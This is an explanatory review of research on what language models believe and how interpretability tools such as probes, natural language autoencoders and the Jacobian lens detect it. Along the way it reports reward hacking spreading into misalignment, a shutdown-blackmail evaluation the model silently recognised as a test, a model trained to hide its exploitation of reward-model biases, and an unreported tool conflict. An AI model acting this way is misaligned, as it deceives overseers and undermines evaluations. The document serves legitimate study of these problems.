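A probe may detect an implanted fact without detecting disbelief. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected some trace of this. When the researchers broke one probe down with a sparse autoencoder, they found that it also relied on features for hypothetical scenarios. That would cast more doubt on the claim that the model believes the fact, because the model might only be supposing it. Even when the probes don't detect an implanted fact, the model may not fully believe it, because it might still represent the fact differently in a way that no linear probe can detect.

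### A belief that later training ignored

If a model really believes something, the belief should presumably affect what it learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can run. Models that learn to reward hack can also become misaligned in unrelated situations. Earlier work had found that telling a model in its training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable there can prevent this spread.

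Jose and Stastny tested whether an implanted belief could replace the prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model appeared to adopt this belief in tests they adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It spoke well of reward hacking, used the idea in related contexts, and defended it more often than the original model did. They then trained it on coding problems with faulty tests, where it learned to hack.

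After learning to hack, models trained without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines ten measures of misalignment, while models trained with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The documents therefore made the misalignment worse. The measures include whether a model would frame a human colleague to expand its own role. The prompt, by contrast, prevented the spread.

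In another experiment, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances did adopt those stances once they learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one, in this case the one between reward hacking and bad behaviour. In both experiments, the model appeared to have acquired the intended belief.

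The experiment found a difference that questions, tasks and debates had not revealed, but it doesn't show that implanted beliefs about oven temperatures are shallow. Unlike a claim about oven temperatures, the claim that reward hacking is acceptable is partly a value judgement, and the documents raised misalignment on one of the measures before the model had learned to hack. The comparison with the prompt is also inexact, because the prompt was present throughout the training on code.

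### Graded belief stability

Two beliefs can be equally strong and still differ in how easily the model's other beliefs would upset them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile, although the two probabilities don't show it.

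Dies and colleagues build on a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, according to which a belief should remain probable given any proposition the believer doesn't reject. They turn this all-or-nothing condition into a proportion:

γ(P) = (number of statements x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements in X)

X contains every other statement in the test set that the model doesn't reject, including those it neither believes nor rejects. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. Suppose X has ten statements, t is 0.5, and P is "Oslo is in Norway", with a probability of 0.9. Given "Bergen is in Norway" or any of seven other statements, the probability stays near 0.9. Given "Oslo is in Sweden" it falls to 0.1, and given "Oslo is in the European Union" it falls to 0.3. The probability stays above 0.5 in 8 of 10 cases, so γ is 0.8.

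A belief's stability can't be read from a single feature alone. A truth direction could correctly give the same reading for the beliefs about Paris and Oslo, because they are equally strong, even if one is more stable. Stability depends on how a belief responds to many other statements. Consistency likewise involves at least two credences, and the success of a revision depends on everything that should change with it. A model might have a feature that tracks how stable its beliefs are, but researchers could confirm this only by checking the feature against those relations.

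To estimate γ, Dies and colleagues sort the statements with the three-way probe sAwMIL. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe classifies as true, so it can be as low as about a third. Another probe estimates Pr(P | x) from the model's activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P."

They applied this to 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. A belief's probability alone typically accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. At least some of the rest was systematic, because the same statements tended to be unusually fragile in different models, though the correlations were modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31.

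It is less clear what these scores measure. Most of the statements in X are irrelevant to P. For example, Surat being in India is no evidence about Oslo, so if a belief about Oslo drops below the threshold given this fact, something other than evidence has disturbed it. The formula counts this case the same way as a real conflict. The disturbance could also come from the probe, whose probabilities are almost never exactly coherent, although small adjustments would usually make them so.

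Dies and colleagues checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then questioned its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced". They measured movement, the average size of the change in the probability of the model's first answer from one turn to the next. If that probability goes from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the movement is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.17. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

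The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The median difference in movement was between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the subject, and the 95 percent confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations. Movement also includes changes in favour of the first answer, so it doesn't measure only loss of confidence. And the challenges express doubt without offering new information, whereas γ concerns what happens to a belief given another proposition.

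Dies and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add others. A different way of estimating Pr(P | x) ranked beliefs similarly but pushed the scores close to 1, so a score such as 0.88 can be interpreted only relative to the method used. They also used the same simple statements, including those with invented names, on which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had tested sAwMIL. Because a false belief that withstood all counterevidence would be highly stable, they treat γ as a description of a model's beliefs, not something developers should try to increase.

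## Is a belief found inside a model the model's own?

A model can represent a belief in detail without holding it. When it reads "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red", it has to represent Anna's belief to answer questions about her, but it should still say that the cup is red. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the cup's colour, and the probe outputs "blue". The model might believe the cup is blue, but more likely the probe has detected Anna's belief, or only that "blue" appears near "cup" in the prompt. If the text had begun "Suppose the cup is blue", the supposition could also produce this output. All of these explanations predict "blue", so the probe's accuracy can't be used to tell which is right. Knowing how a model tracks who believes what helps to distinguish them.

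### Looking up what a character believes

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about very short stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. Carla therefore believes the cup contains coffee, but if the question is what Bob believes it contains, the right answer is "unknown". The model answered 95.7 percent of such questions correctly.

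It does so with a mechanism that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, which works rather like a cloakroom ticket. The model places one copy of a marker next to a piece of information and another copy at a later token. If the information is needed there, attention matches the two copies and fetches it. The markers record order, so Carla is the second character, the cup the second object and coffee the second drink. Answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks:

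1. The binding lookback finds the right drink. At the token "coffee", the model stores the markers for Carla and the cup together with the marker "second drink". The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their markers also reach the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them with the stored copies and brings back "second drink", but not yet the word "coffee".
2. The answer lookback finds the word. Attention uses "second drink" to return to the same token and fetch "coffee".

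The best evidence for these two steps comes from patching. The researchers wrote another story, in which Carla first fills her cup with tea and Bob then fills his bottle with water. They copied the activation at the last token of this story's prompt into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied activation must have held "first drink" at that stage, because the first drink in the original story was beer.

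The model uses a third lookback when the story says that Bob can see what Carla does. It creates a marker for this relation at the sentence that states it. At later tokens, the model uses the marker to fetch information about Carla, and its answer for Bob changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The fetched information is probably Carla's own order marker, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to establish this.

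Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in a larger Llama model and in Qwen2.5-14B. The mechanism keeps track of information in a text, and most of it would work equally well for answering a question about what is in the cup. It also shows how much a probe's result depends on the token and layer the researcher chooses. At the last token, a probe for "coffee" would probably find nothing until after layer 52, although earlier layers have already determined which drink Carla has in mind.

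### One slot and two routers

These stories don't show how a model keeps a false belief apart from the facts, because their characters are either right or unaware. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, using texts like the one about Anna's cup. They looked for a small part of the activations that controls the answer. If copying that part from a text in which Anna believes the cup is red changes the answer about her from "blue" to "red", then that part holds the colour.

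They found such a part and called it the value slot. It doesn't distinguish belief from reality. A slot located with questions about Anna's belief gave nearly as much control over answers about the cup's real colour, and vice versa. In the table, a score of 1 means equal control over both kinds of answer, and random directions scored about 0.03.

| | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
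| Slot's control over the other kind of answer | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Largest effect of the wrong router | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

A second part of the activations, at the end of the question, separates belief from reality. The researchers call it a router. If the question is "The cup is", the models usually give the real colour, red. The researchers copied in the router from a text about someone's belief about a different object and colour, such as that a box is green. The answer always changed to "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup is, and never to "green". The router therefore specifies whose view to read, not a colour. Reality has a separate router, and the last row shows that each contributes little to answering the other's kind of question. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about the character's belief from 96 percent to zero.

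A text may state Anna's belief, or it may say only what she saw, in which case the model has to infer the belief, apparently by a lookback. Changing which painter a character saw changed the inferred belief in about 99 percent of cases but had almost no effect on stated beliefs. Both kinds of belief still end up largely in the same slot, and a companion paper by Steele and colleagues reports the same arrangement for fiction and counterfactuals. Reading the slot alone therefore wouldn't distinguish a stated belief from an inferred one, or a belief from a supposition.

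A probe can also detect information outside the slot. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. The slot's control over the answer doesn't depend on this information, but a researcher who found it might wrongly conclude that the model distinguishes belief from reality at that word.

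The cup's colour comes only from the prompt ("In reality the cup is red"), and this limits the experiment more here than the small size of the models. The cup doesn't exist, so the model has no knowledge of its own about the colour. The reality router selects what the text presents as fact, which may differ from what the model takes to be true. A text saying only that Anna believes Oslo is in Sweden would be a better test, because the correct location would have to come from the weights.

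Other evidence suggests that models represent the facts of a story and a character's beliefs in different layers. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained probes for both on models of different sizes, with control tasks to rule out chance patterns. According to Steele and colleagues, these probes found the facts in the earliest layers and the character's belief only in intermediate ones. Larger and fine-tuned models represented others' beliefs better, and targeted changes to the activations corrected some wrong answers. But the representations were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so a probe's failure to find Anna's belief after a change of wording doesn't show that the model no longer represents it.

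### Who would the believer be?

If researchers found a belief that wasn't Anna's or any other character's in the story, they might call it the model's own, but "the model" could refer to several things. Chalmers asks what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out his candidate answers and add some of their own in *Where is the Mind?*.

One candidate is the network itself, meaning the architecture and its weights. It is a natural owner for stored beliefs because they are available in every conversation. Chalmers rejects it as the thing people talk to because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts for one set of beliefs and desires to describe it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) makes the related point that a model trained on text by people who disagree starts without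 a commitment to any particular beliefs, and the context narrows down what the writer might believe. If a text says that rutabagas are sentient, the model has to predict what else someone who thinks so would write. This objection is strong for disputed claims but weaker for Oslo, since what a text says about its location hardly depends on who is writing.

The hardware is a worse candidate because successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may process many conversations at once.

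The remaining candidates for the belief's owner exist within a single conversation. A virtual instance is the network as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Some services switch models partway through, so Chalmers prefers the thread, a sequence of virtual instances that continue the conversation in turn. It is the thread that appears to remember what the user said and to stick to its views. Beckmann and Butlin object that a new model can't use its predecessor's internal states and has to compute its own by rereading the transcript. If the switch came in the middle of Haiku's line about the carrot, the plan to end on "rabbit" could be lost. They therefore count two minds in such a conversation, if there are any.

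The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists even without a switch, because only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also carries stored activations forward. In a preliminary experiment, they used a conversation that gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to speak as though it were conscious, then altered the stored activations from the model's own earlier replies without changing the transcript. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the change and a "language model" every time afterwards. The stored activations therefore made the difference. This answers Birch's claim about what connects the steps, though such a connection could exist without any beliefs.

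### The Assistant as a character

The belief could also belong to the character the model plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* proposed in 2023 that describing a chatbot as playing a role lets people use words such as "knows" without taking them literally. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters when it first learns to predict text, and further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it can be misleading to ascribe beliefs to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, just as people discuss what a character in a novel believes.

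Their main evidence is how training generalises. For example, models trained to write insecure code can start expressing a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. As with reward hacking, changing the training prompt can prevent this. In this case, the user asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages code unprompted is probably malicious, whereas someone who does it on request is only being helpful, so the prompt affects how training changes the network's predictions about the Assistant's character. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a similar effect with beliefs. The researchers trained ten models on brief reactions written from the viewpoint of someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as being incapable. The models' answers to a clinician-written questionnaire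 then shifted towards that belief by 14 to 24 percentage points on levels that the training hadn't covered.

The account also explains how a character's beliefs can differ from those of whatever produces the character. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know this is wrong or may be making the same mistake. Similarly, when the Assistant gets a fact wrong, the network may have the right answer available.

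There is some evidence that the Assistant character doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers it a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. The text stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent, while the version of the model before assistant training typically gave each about the same probability. The Assistant's preference therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues remain unsure whether the network has goals of its own behind the character, has a simple mechanism for choosing characters, or only simulates.

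*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further in favour of characters. It argues from interpretationism that a character has a mind if ascribing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour well, and that the underlying network has no mind. Beckmann and Butlin also take characters seriously as candidates, but they point out that a new character taking over in the middle of a conversation would start with its predecessor's memories, because it can still draw on everything the predecessor said and planned.

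If the Assistant is a character, its beliefs are also attributed beliefs, and the network would represent them much as it represents Anna's. But the Assistant's beliefs would guide the system's advice and actions, while Anna's would affect only what the system says about Anna.

### Changing the speaker and leaving the story

Two tests follow from this. Researchers could change who is speaking and see whether the state survives, and they could check whether it guides what the system does outside the story. Each possible owner leads to different predictions:

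| Owner of the belief | Another character starts speaking | The Assistant gives advice outside the story |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Belief stays linked to Anna | No effect |
| The Assistant | Belief no longer applies | Guides the advice |
| The conversation | Belief remains, but only in this conversation | Guides the advice |
| The network | Belief remains, also in new conversations | Guides the advice, unless the Assistant is playing ignorant |

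Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, come closest to the first test. They found a truth direction in Gemma 3 27B using basic questions, each followed by "Yes" or "No". They included prompts that told the model to give the opposite of every real answer, so that the direction wouldn't just track which answer was expected. Then they gave the model scripted conversations to process as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model's side describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. By the end, the direction marked false answers about chakras as true and true ones as false, while its readings for basic science questions were largely unaffected. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The direction's readings flipped back and forth depending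 on which side the model was speaking for.

A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect. Reading about a false claim thus seems to matter much less than having apparently made it, which is reassuring for anyone worried that a truth probe will confuse Anna's belief with the model's. (The researchers didn't test whether these readings influenced what the model wrote.)

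Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and that its beliefs hadn't fundamentally changed. Beckmann and Butlin cite the same result as evidence that what a model represents as true can depend on the character it is playing. The two readings are compatible if the beliefs belong to the character. But Beckmann and Butlin also describe work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures convincingly while their representations of truth stayed largely intact. Emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. The new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained also kept working when a model spoke as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Playing a role briefly may therefore leave the Assistant's beliefs unchanged, while a long conversation or further training can change them.

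Researchers have run only part of the second test. Slocum and colleagues showed that implanted facts can affect code for a smart oven, and Cooney and colleagues used a translation task to show that a model was acting on a hidden assumption about its user. Neither study started with a belief attributed to a character. Prakash and colleagues and Steele and colleagues started with such beliefs, but they measured only answers about the story.

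A complete test could use a text in which Anna believes that Oslo is in Sweden. Researchers would alter the state that represents her belief, then ask what currency she will pack and what currency the user should take to Oslo. If only the first answer changed, the belief was Anna's and not the model's. The researchers would have to choose the state carefully because the model uses the same value slot to answer questions about belief and about reality. Overwriting that slot might change the advice to the user even if the model had never agreed with Anna.

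## Can a tool report beliefs that nobody thought to look for?

To find out who believes that Oslo is in Sweden, a researcher first has to think of asking about Oslo. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model may not know which propositions to ask about. Chalmers proposes a tool for this, which he calls a thought logger. It would take the computational facts about an AI system, such as its weights and activations, and produce a running list of its propositional attitudes. His sample log is for a system playing chess:

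| Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game of chess |
| Judgement, with a credence of 0.8 | Moving my queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |
| Action | I move my queen to f8 |

The log explains the move because it records attitudes as well as propositions. A complete log is impossible, however. A system that believes Oslo is in Norway arguably also believes "Oslo is in Norway or the moon is made of cheese", and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, the most important attitudes, or those that match a search. Ideally the log would also give reasons, for instance by linking the goal of moving the queen to the judgement that this will win.

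### Building propositions from parts

Probes can produce something like a log when the domain is very small. In work from 2023 that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. When they altered the activations so that a black piece on one square read as white, the network's moves suited the altered board. An Othello board has 64 squares, each empty, black or white, so 192 propositions cover every possible state of every square. Nobody can list all the propositions that a chatbot might believe, let alone label each one true or false to train the probes.

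A truth probe partly solves this problem, since a single probe can score statements on many subjects. But somebody still has to write each statement and have the model read it. For example, the probe could score "This conversation is a test" only after a researcher had thought of that possibility, and reading the sentence might itself put the idea into the model's activations.

In 2024 Feng and colleagues developed propositional probes, which assemble propositions from parts. According to Chalmers, they work in three steps:

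1. One probe finds the names in a text, such as Greg, and another finds the countries, such as Italy.
2. A binding probe uses the matching values in their activations to work out which name belongs with which country.
3. The method combines the two into a proposition, LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

The probes in the first step have to recognise only a thousand names and 200 countries to cover all 200,000 propositions about who lives where. But the method can't output that Greg dislikes Italy, because nobody has supplied a probe for dislike. Chalmers calls the method suggestive but far from open-ended. The method also recovers what a text describes, so LivesIn(Greg, Italy) could appear in the log whether the model believed this, supposed it or attributed it to Anna.

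### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a method that needs no list of names, relations or propositions. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as a sparse autoencoder does, but the compressed version is a passage of English. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

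1. The researchers save an activation a from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer V, receives this activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. It never sees the text that produced the activation.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and computes an activation from it.
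4. Training adjusts both copies to bring the result closer to the original.

loss = ‖a − R(V(a))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of description that led to good reconstructions. To measure progress, the researchers compare the average loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation ā:

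fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖a − R(V(a))‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs, they degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore now begin by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The prompt asked Claude what a language model reading a passage must be "thinking about" where the passage breaks off, so the verbalizer starts by imitating Claude's guesses about a model's thoughts.

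The two copies could also develop a private code hidden in normal-looking English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it, or translating it into French before giving it to the reconstructor. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### How far to trust the descriptions

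To see whether the descriptions became more informative, the researchers built five tests in which they knew roughly what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the text revealed it. Results improved during training for all three Claude models tested, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 percent. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that an NLA is better than reading the transcript.

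The descriptions also contain many false claims, and further training didn't make these less common. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Researchers could check these claims against the text, but they have no comparable error rate for claims about what the model was thinking.

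Despite these errors, an NLA has turned up something that nobody was looking for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian and before the message contained a plausible clue. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, and they then found such examples in the training data.

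It is hard to see why anyone would have trained a probe beforehand for the proposition that the user is a native Russian speaker. If the model believed this, the belief would explain why it used Russian. A learned association between certain cues and Russian would also explain it, and the faulty examples could have produced either the belief or the association.

NLAs also helped in a test of automated auditing. The researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained partly on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models (systems that score a model's answers during training). Further training taught it to exploit these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it did so. AI agents then had to find out why it behaved this way. The website Noqta reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less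 than 3 percent without one.

Some descriptions even named the Oxford study, although the texts used to train the NLA didn't mention it. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so this information could have come from the verbalizer's own weights. An auditor can use a clue whatever its source, but the source matters a great deal to someone who wants to say what the model believed at that moment. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

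NLAs also use too much compute to serve as thought loggers. At 500 tokens per description, describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe longer transcripts in full.

### The test that Claude didn't mention

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. One test checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and it never wrote in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

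To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model check the 50 descriptions for signs that the model recognised a test. One such description was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 percent of them.

The NLA flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. Noqta reports rates of about 16 percent for coding tasks that tempt the model to do something destructive, 26 percent for a coding benchmark, and under 1 percent for real conversations.

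These rates depend heavily on the number of tokens checked. Suppose that one description in a hundred mentions a test, independently of the others. Checking 50 tokens would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40 percent of transcripts, while checking 10 would flag about 10 percent. A rate of 26 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model's credence in being tested was 0.26. The method can also miss awareness that the model expresses in writing. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than could be identified from the model's own written remarks, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell near those remarks.

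Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check the descriptions against the model's true belief, which nobody can observe. They changed things that should affect the belief and looked at whether the NLA's rate moved with them:

- **Real use:** the rate was low in ordinary conversations and coding sessions.
- **Steering:** adding a direction for being tested raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
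- **Realism:** they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations. A multiple-choice chemistry problem, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound and couldn't tell which one it was. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Together these results make it unlikely that the verbalizer produces its remarks about tests at random. The steering result is weaker evidence about belief than it seems, because the researchers derived the direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding that direction could put the subject of testing into the activations without changing the model's beliefs.

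### Words the model is ready to say

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, does without a second language model that could add guesses of its own. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it with an average over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂a_final / ∂a

scores = W · norm(J·a)

Here a is an activation at an intermediate layer, and a_final is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The derivative describes how a small change in a would change a_final. W is the model's matrix for turning a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and norm is a rescaling step. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's reading of a.

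Averaging matters because an activation can have an unusual effect in a particular prompt. In a text about money, an activation for Norway might make the model write "krone", but over many prompts it would mostly make "Norway" more likely. The lens therefore shows words the model is ready to write if the context calls for them, even when it writes something else. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

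The experiments also provide evidence that the model reasons with these representations. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning that it had to do without writing out the steps. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" or "fictional". Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown, so they had been affecting what it did, whatever they stood for.

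In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the representations that this training had added largely undid the improvement. This supports the idea that what a model is ready to say also guides its behavior when it doesn't say it.

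A thought logger would need more than these words. The standard lens gives single tokens, and "fictional" doesn't specify what is fictional. The same word appeared when the model was playing a character other than Claude, and there it seemed to refer to the model's own reply, not the user's scenario. Extensions of the lens can find longer phrases, but even "fictional scenario" wouldn't show whether the model had concluded that the scenario was fictional or was only considering the possibility.

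### Belief, topic or guess?

An NLA description might contain the sentence "The model believes it is being tested." The word "believes" is weak evidence that the model holds this belief, because the verbalizer learned its style from guesses about what a model would be thinking. The sentence could report a belief, reflect a topic represented in the model, or be the verbalizer's own inference.

| Reading | Where the sentence should appear | Further evidence needed |
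|---|---|---|
| Belief | In tests the model has seen through, even if the prompt never mentions testing | Changing the state affects several choices that depend on whether the situation is real |
| Topic | In any conversation about testing, including real work on designing tests | The same state appears in those conversations, without making the model act as if it were in a test |
| Guess | Wherever the activation contains something the verbalizer associates with tests | Other methods find no sign of testing in that activation, and deleting the sentence doesn't worsen the reconstruction |

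In at least two cases, the NLA was probably picking up the topic of the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 real coding sessions, and the NLA had flagged two of them. In both, the user and the model were discussing how to design evaluations. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing such sessions with realistic tests whose prompts don't mention evaluation.

The verbalizer's own knowledge may explain some of the other cases. One description that counted as a sign of awareness mentioned a "GPQA-style question", after a well-known set of hard science problems. The activation may have encoded only a difficult multiple-choice question about chemistry, and the verbalizer may have added the benchmark's name. Deleting the claim from the description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets would help a little in checking this. Removing true claims about the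 text worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases. A linear probe or the Jacobian lens would be a better check because neither can draw on a language model's general knowledge.

Timing can help identify the attitude. In one case from the audit, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception at the token where it gave the answer, but not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. Circuit tracing supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result more than on the tool's.

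The best evidence that an NLA can find a belief comes from a small experiment about rewards. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. Since the edit didn't name any number, it can't have worked simply by making certain numbers more likely, and it seems to have changed how the model interpreted the formula.

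Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this a latent belief. The experiment shows that a state with roughly the right content affects a choice, but it tested only one choice. Small changes to the prompt could also alter how the model behaved even without steering, and the effect seems impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public service. A belief about the reward should also affect what the model says if someone asks how its answer will be scored. Likewise, a model that believes it is in a test should expect its emails to reach nobody, and should plan differently when a task depends on a reply.

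### Asking the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test, though this would take far fewer resources. The question can prompt the model to look back through the whole conversation and draw a conclusion it hadn't drawn before, and the model might also lie.

Even an honest answer is useful only if the model has some access to its own states. To test for this access, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected a known concept into a model by steering it with a direction for that concept, then asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could sometimes report that something was there and name the concept correctly, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

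A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied noticing them, although its activations showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, the rate at which the model reported injected concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with few extra false alarms. Its reports then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, compared with log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits for perfect identification if all nine were equally common.

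Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such results fall short of introspection. In their view, a model shouldn't be able to pass a proper test using only the input, and the test must require the model to represent its own state as well as respond to it. They found that models couldn't reliably tell tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input, so the models may be detecting only that something is odd. In another kind of test, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and classifiers that saw only the input did just as well.

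In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a related standard, that introspection should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same resources or fewer. Their experiments concern temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model that has just written something wild might correctly infer that its temperature is high, but so could anyone who read the text.

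*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of work on concept injection and repeats the existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. Only the companies that built the most promising models can study them directly, and Shiller thinks it is up to researchers there to show that these models really are different. Even a clear success would be some way from thought logging, because noticing an injected concept isn't the same as reporting a belief.

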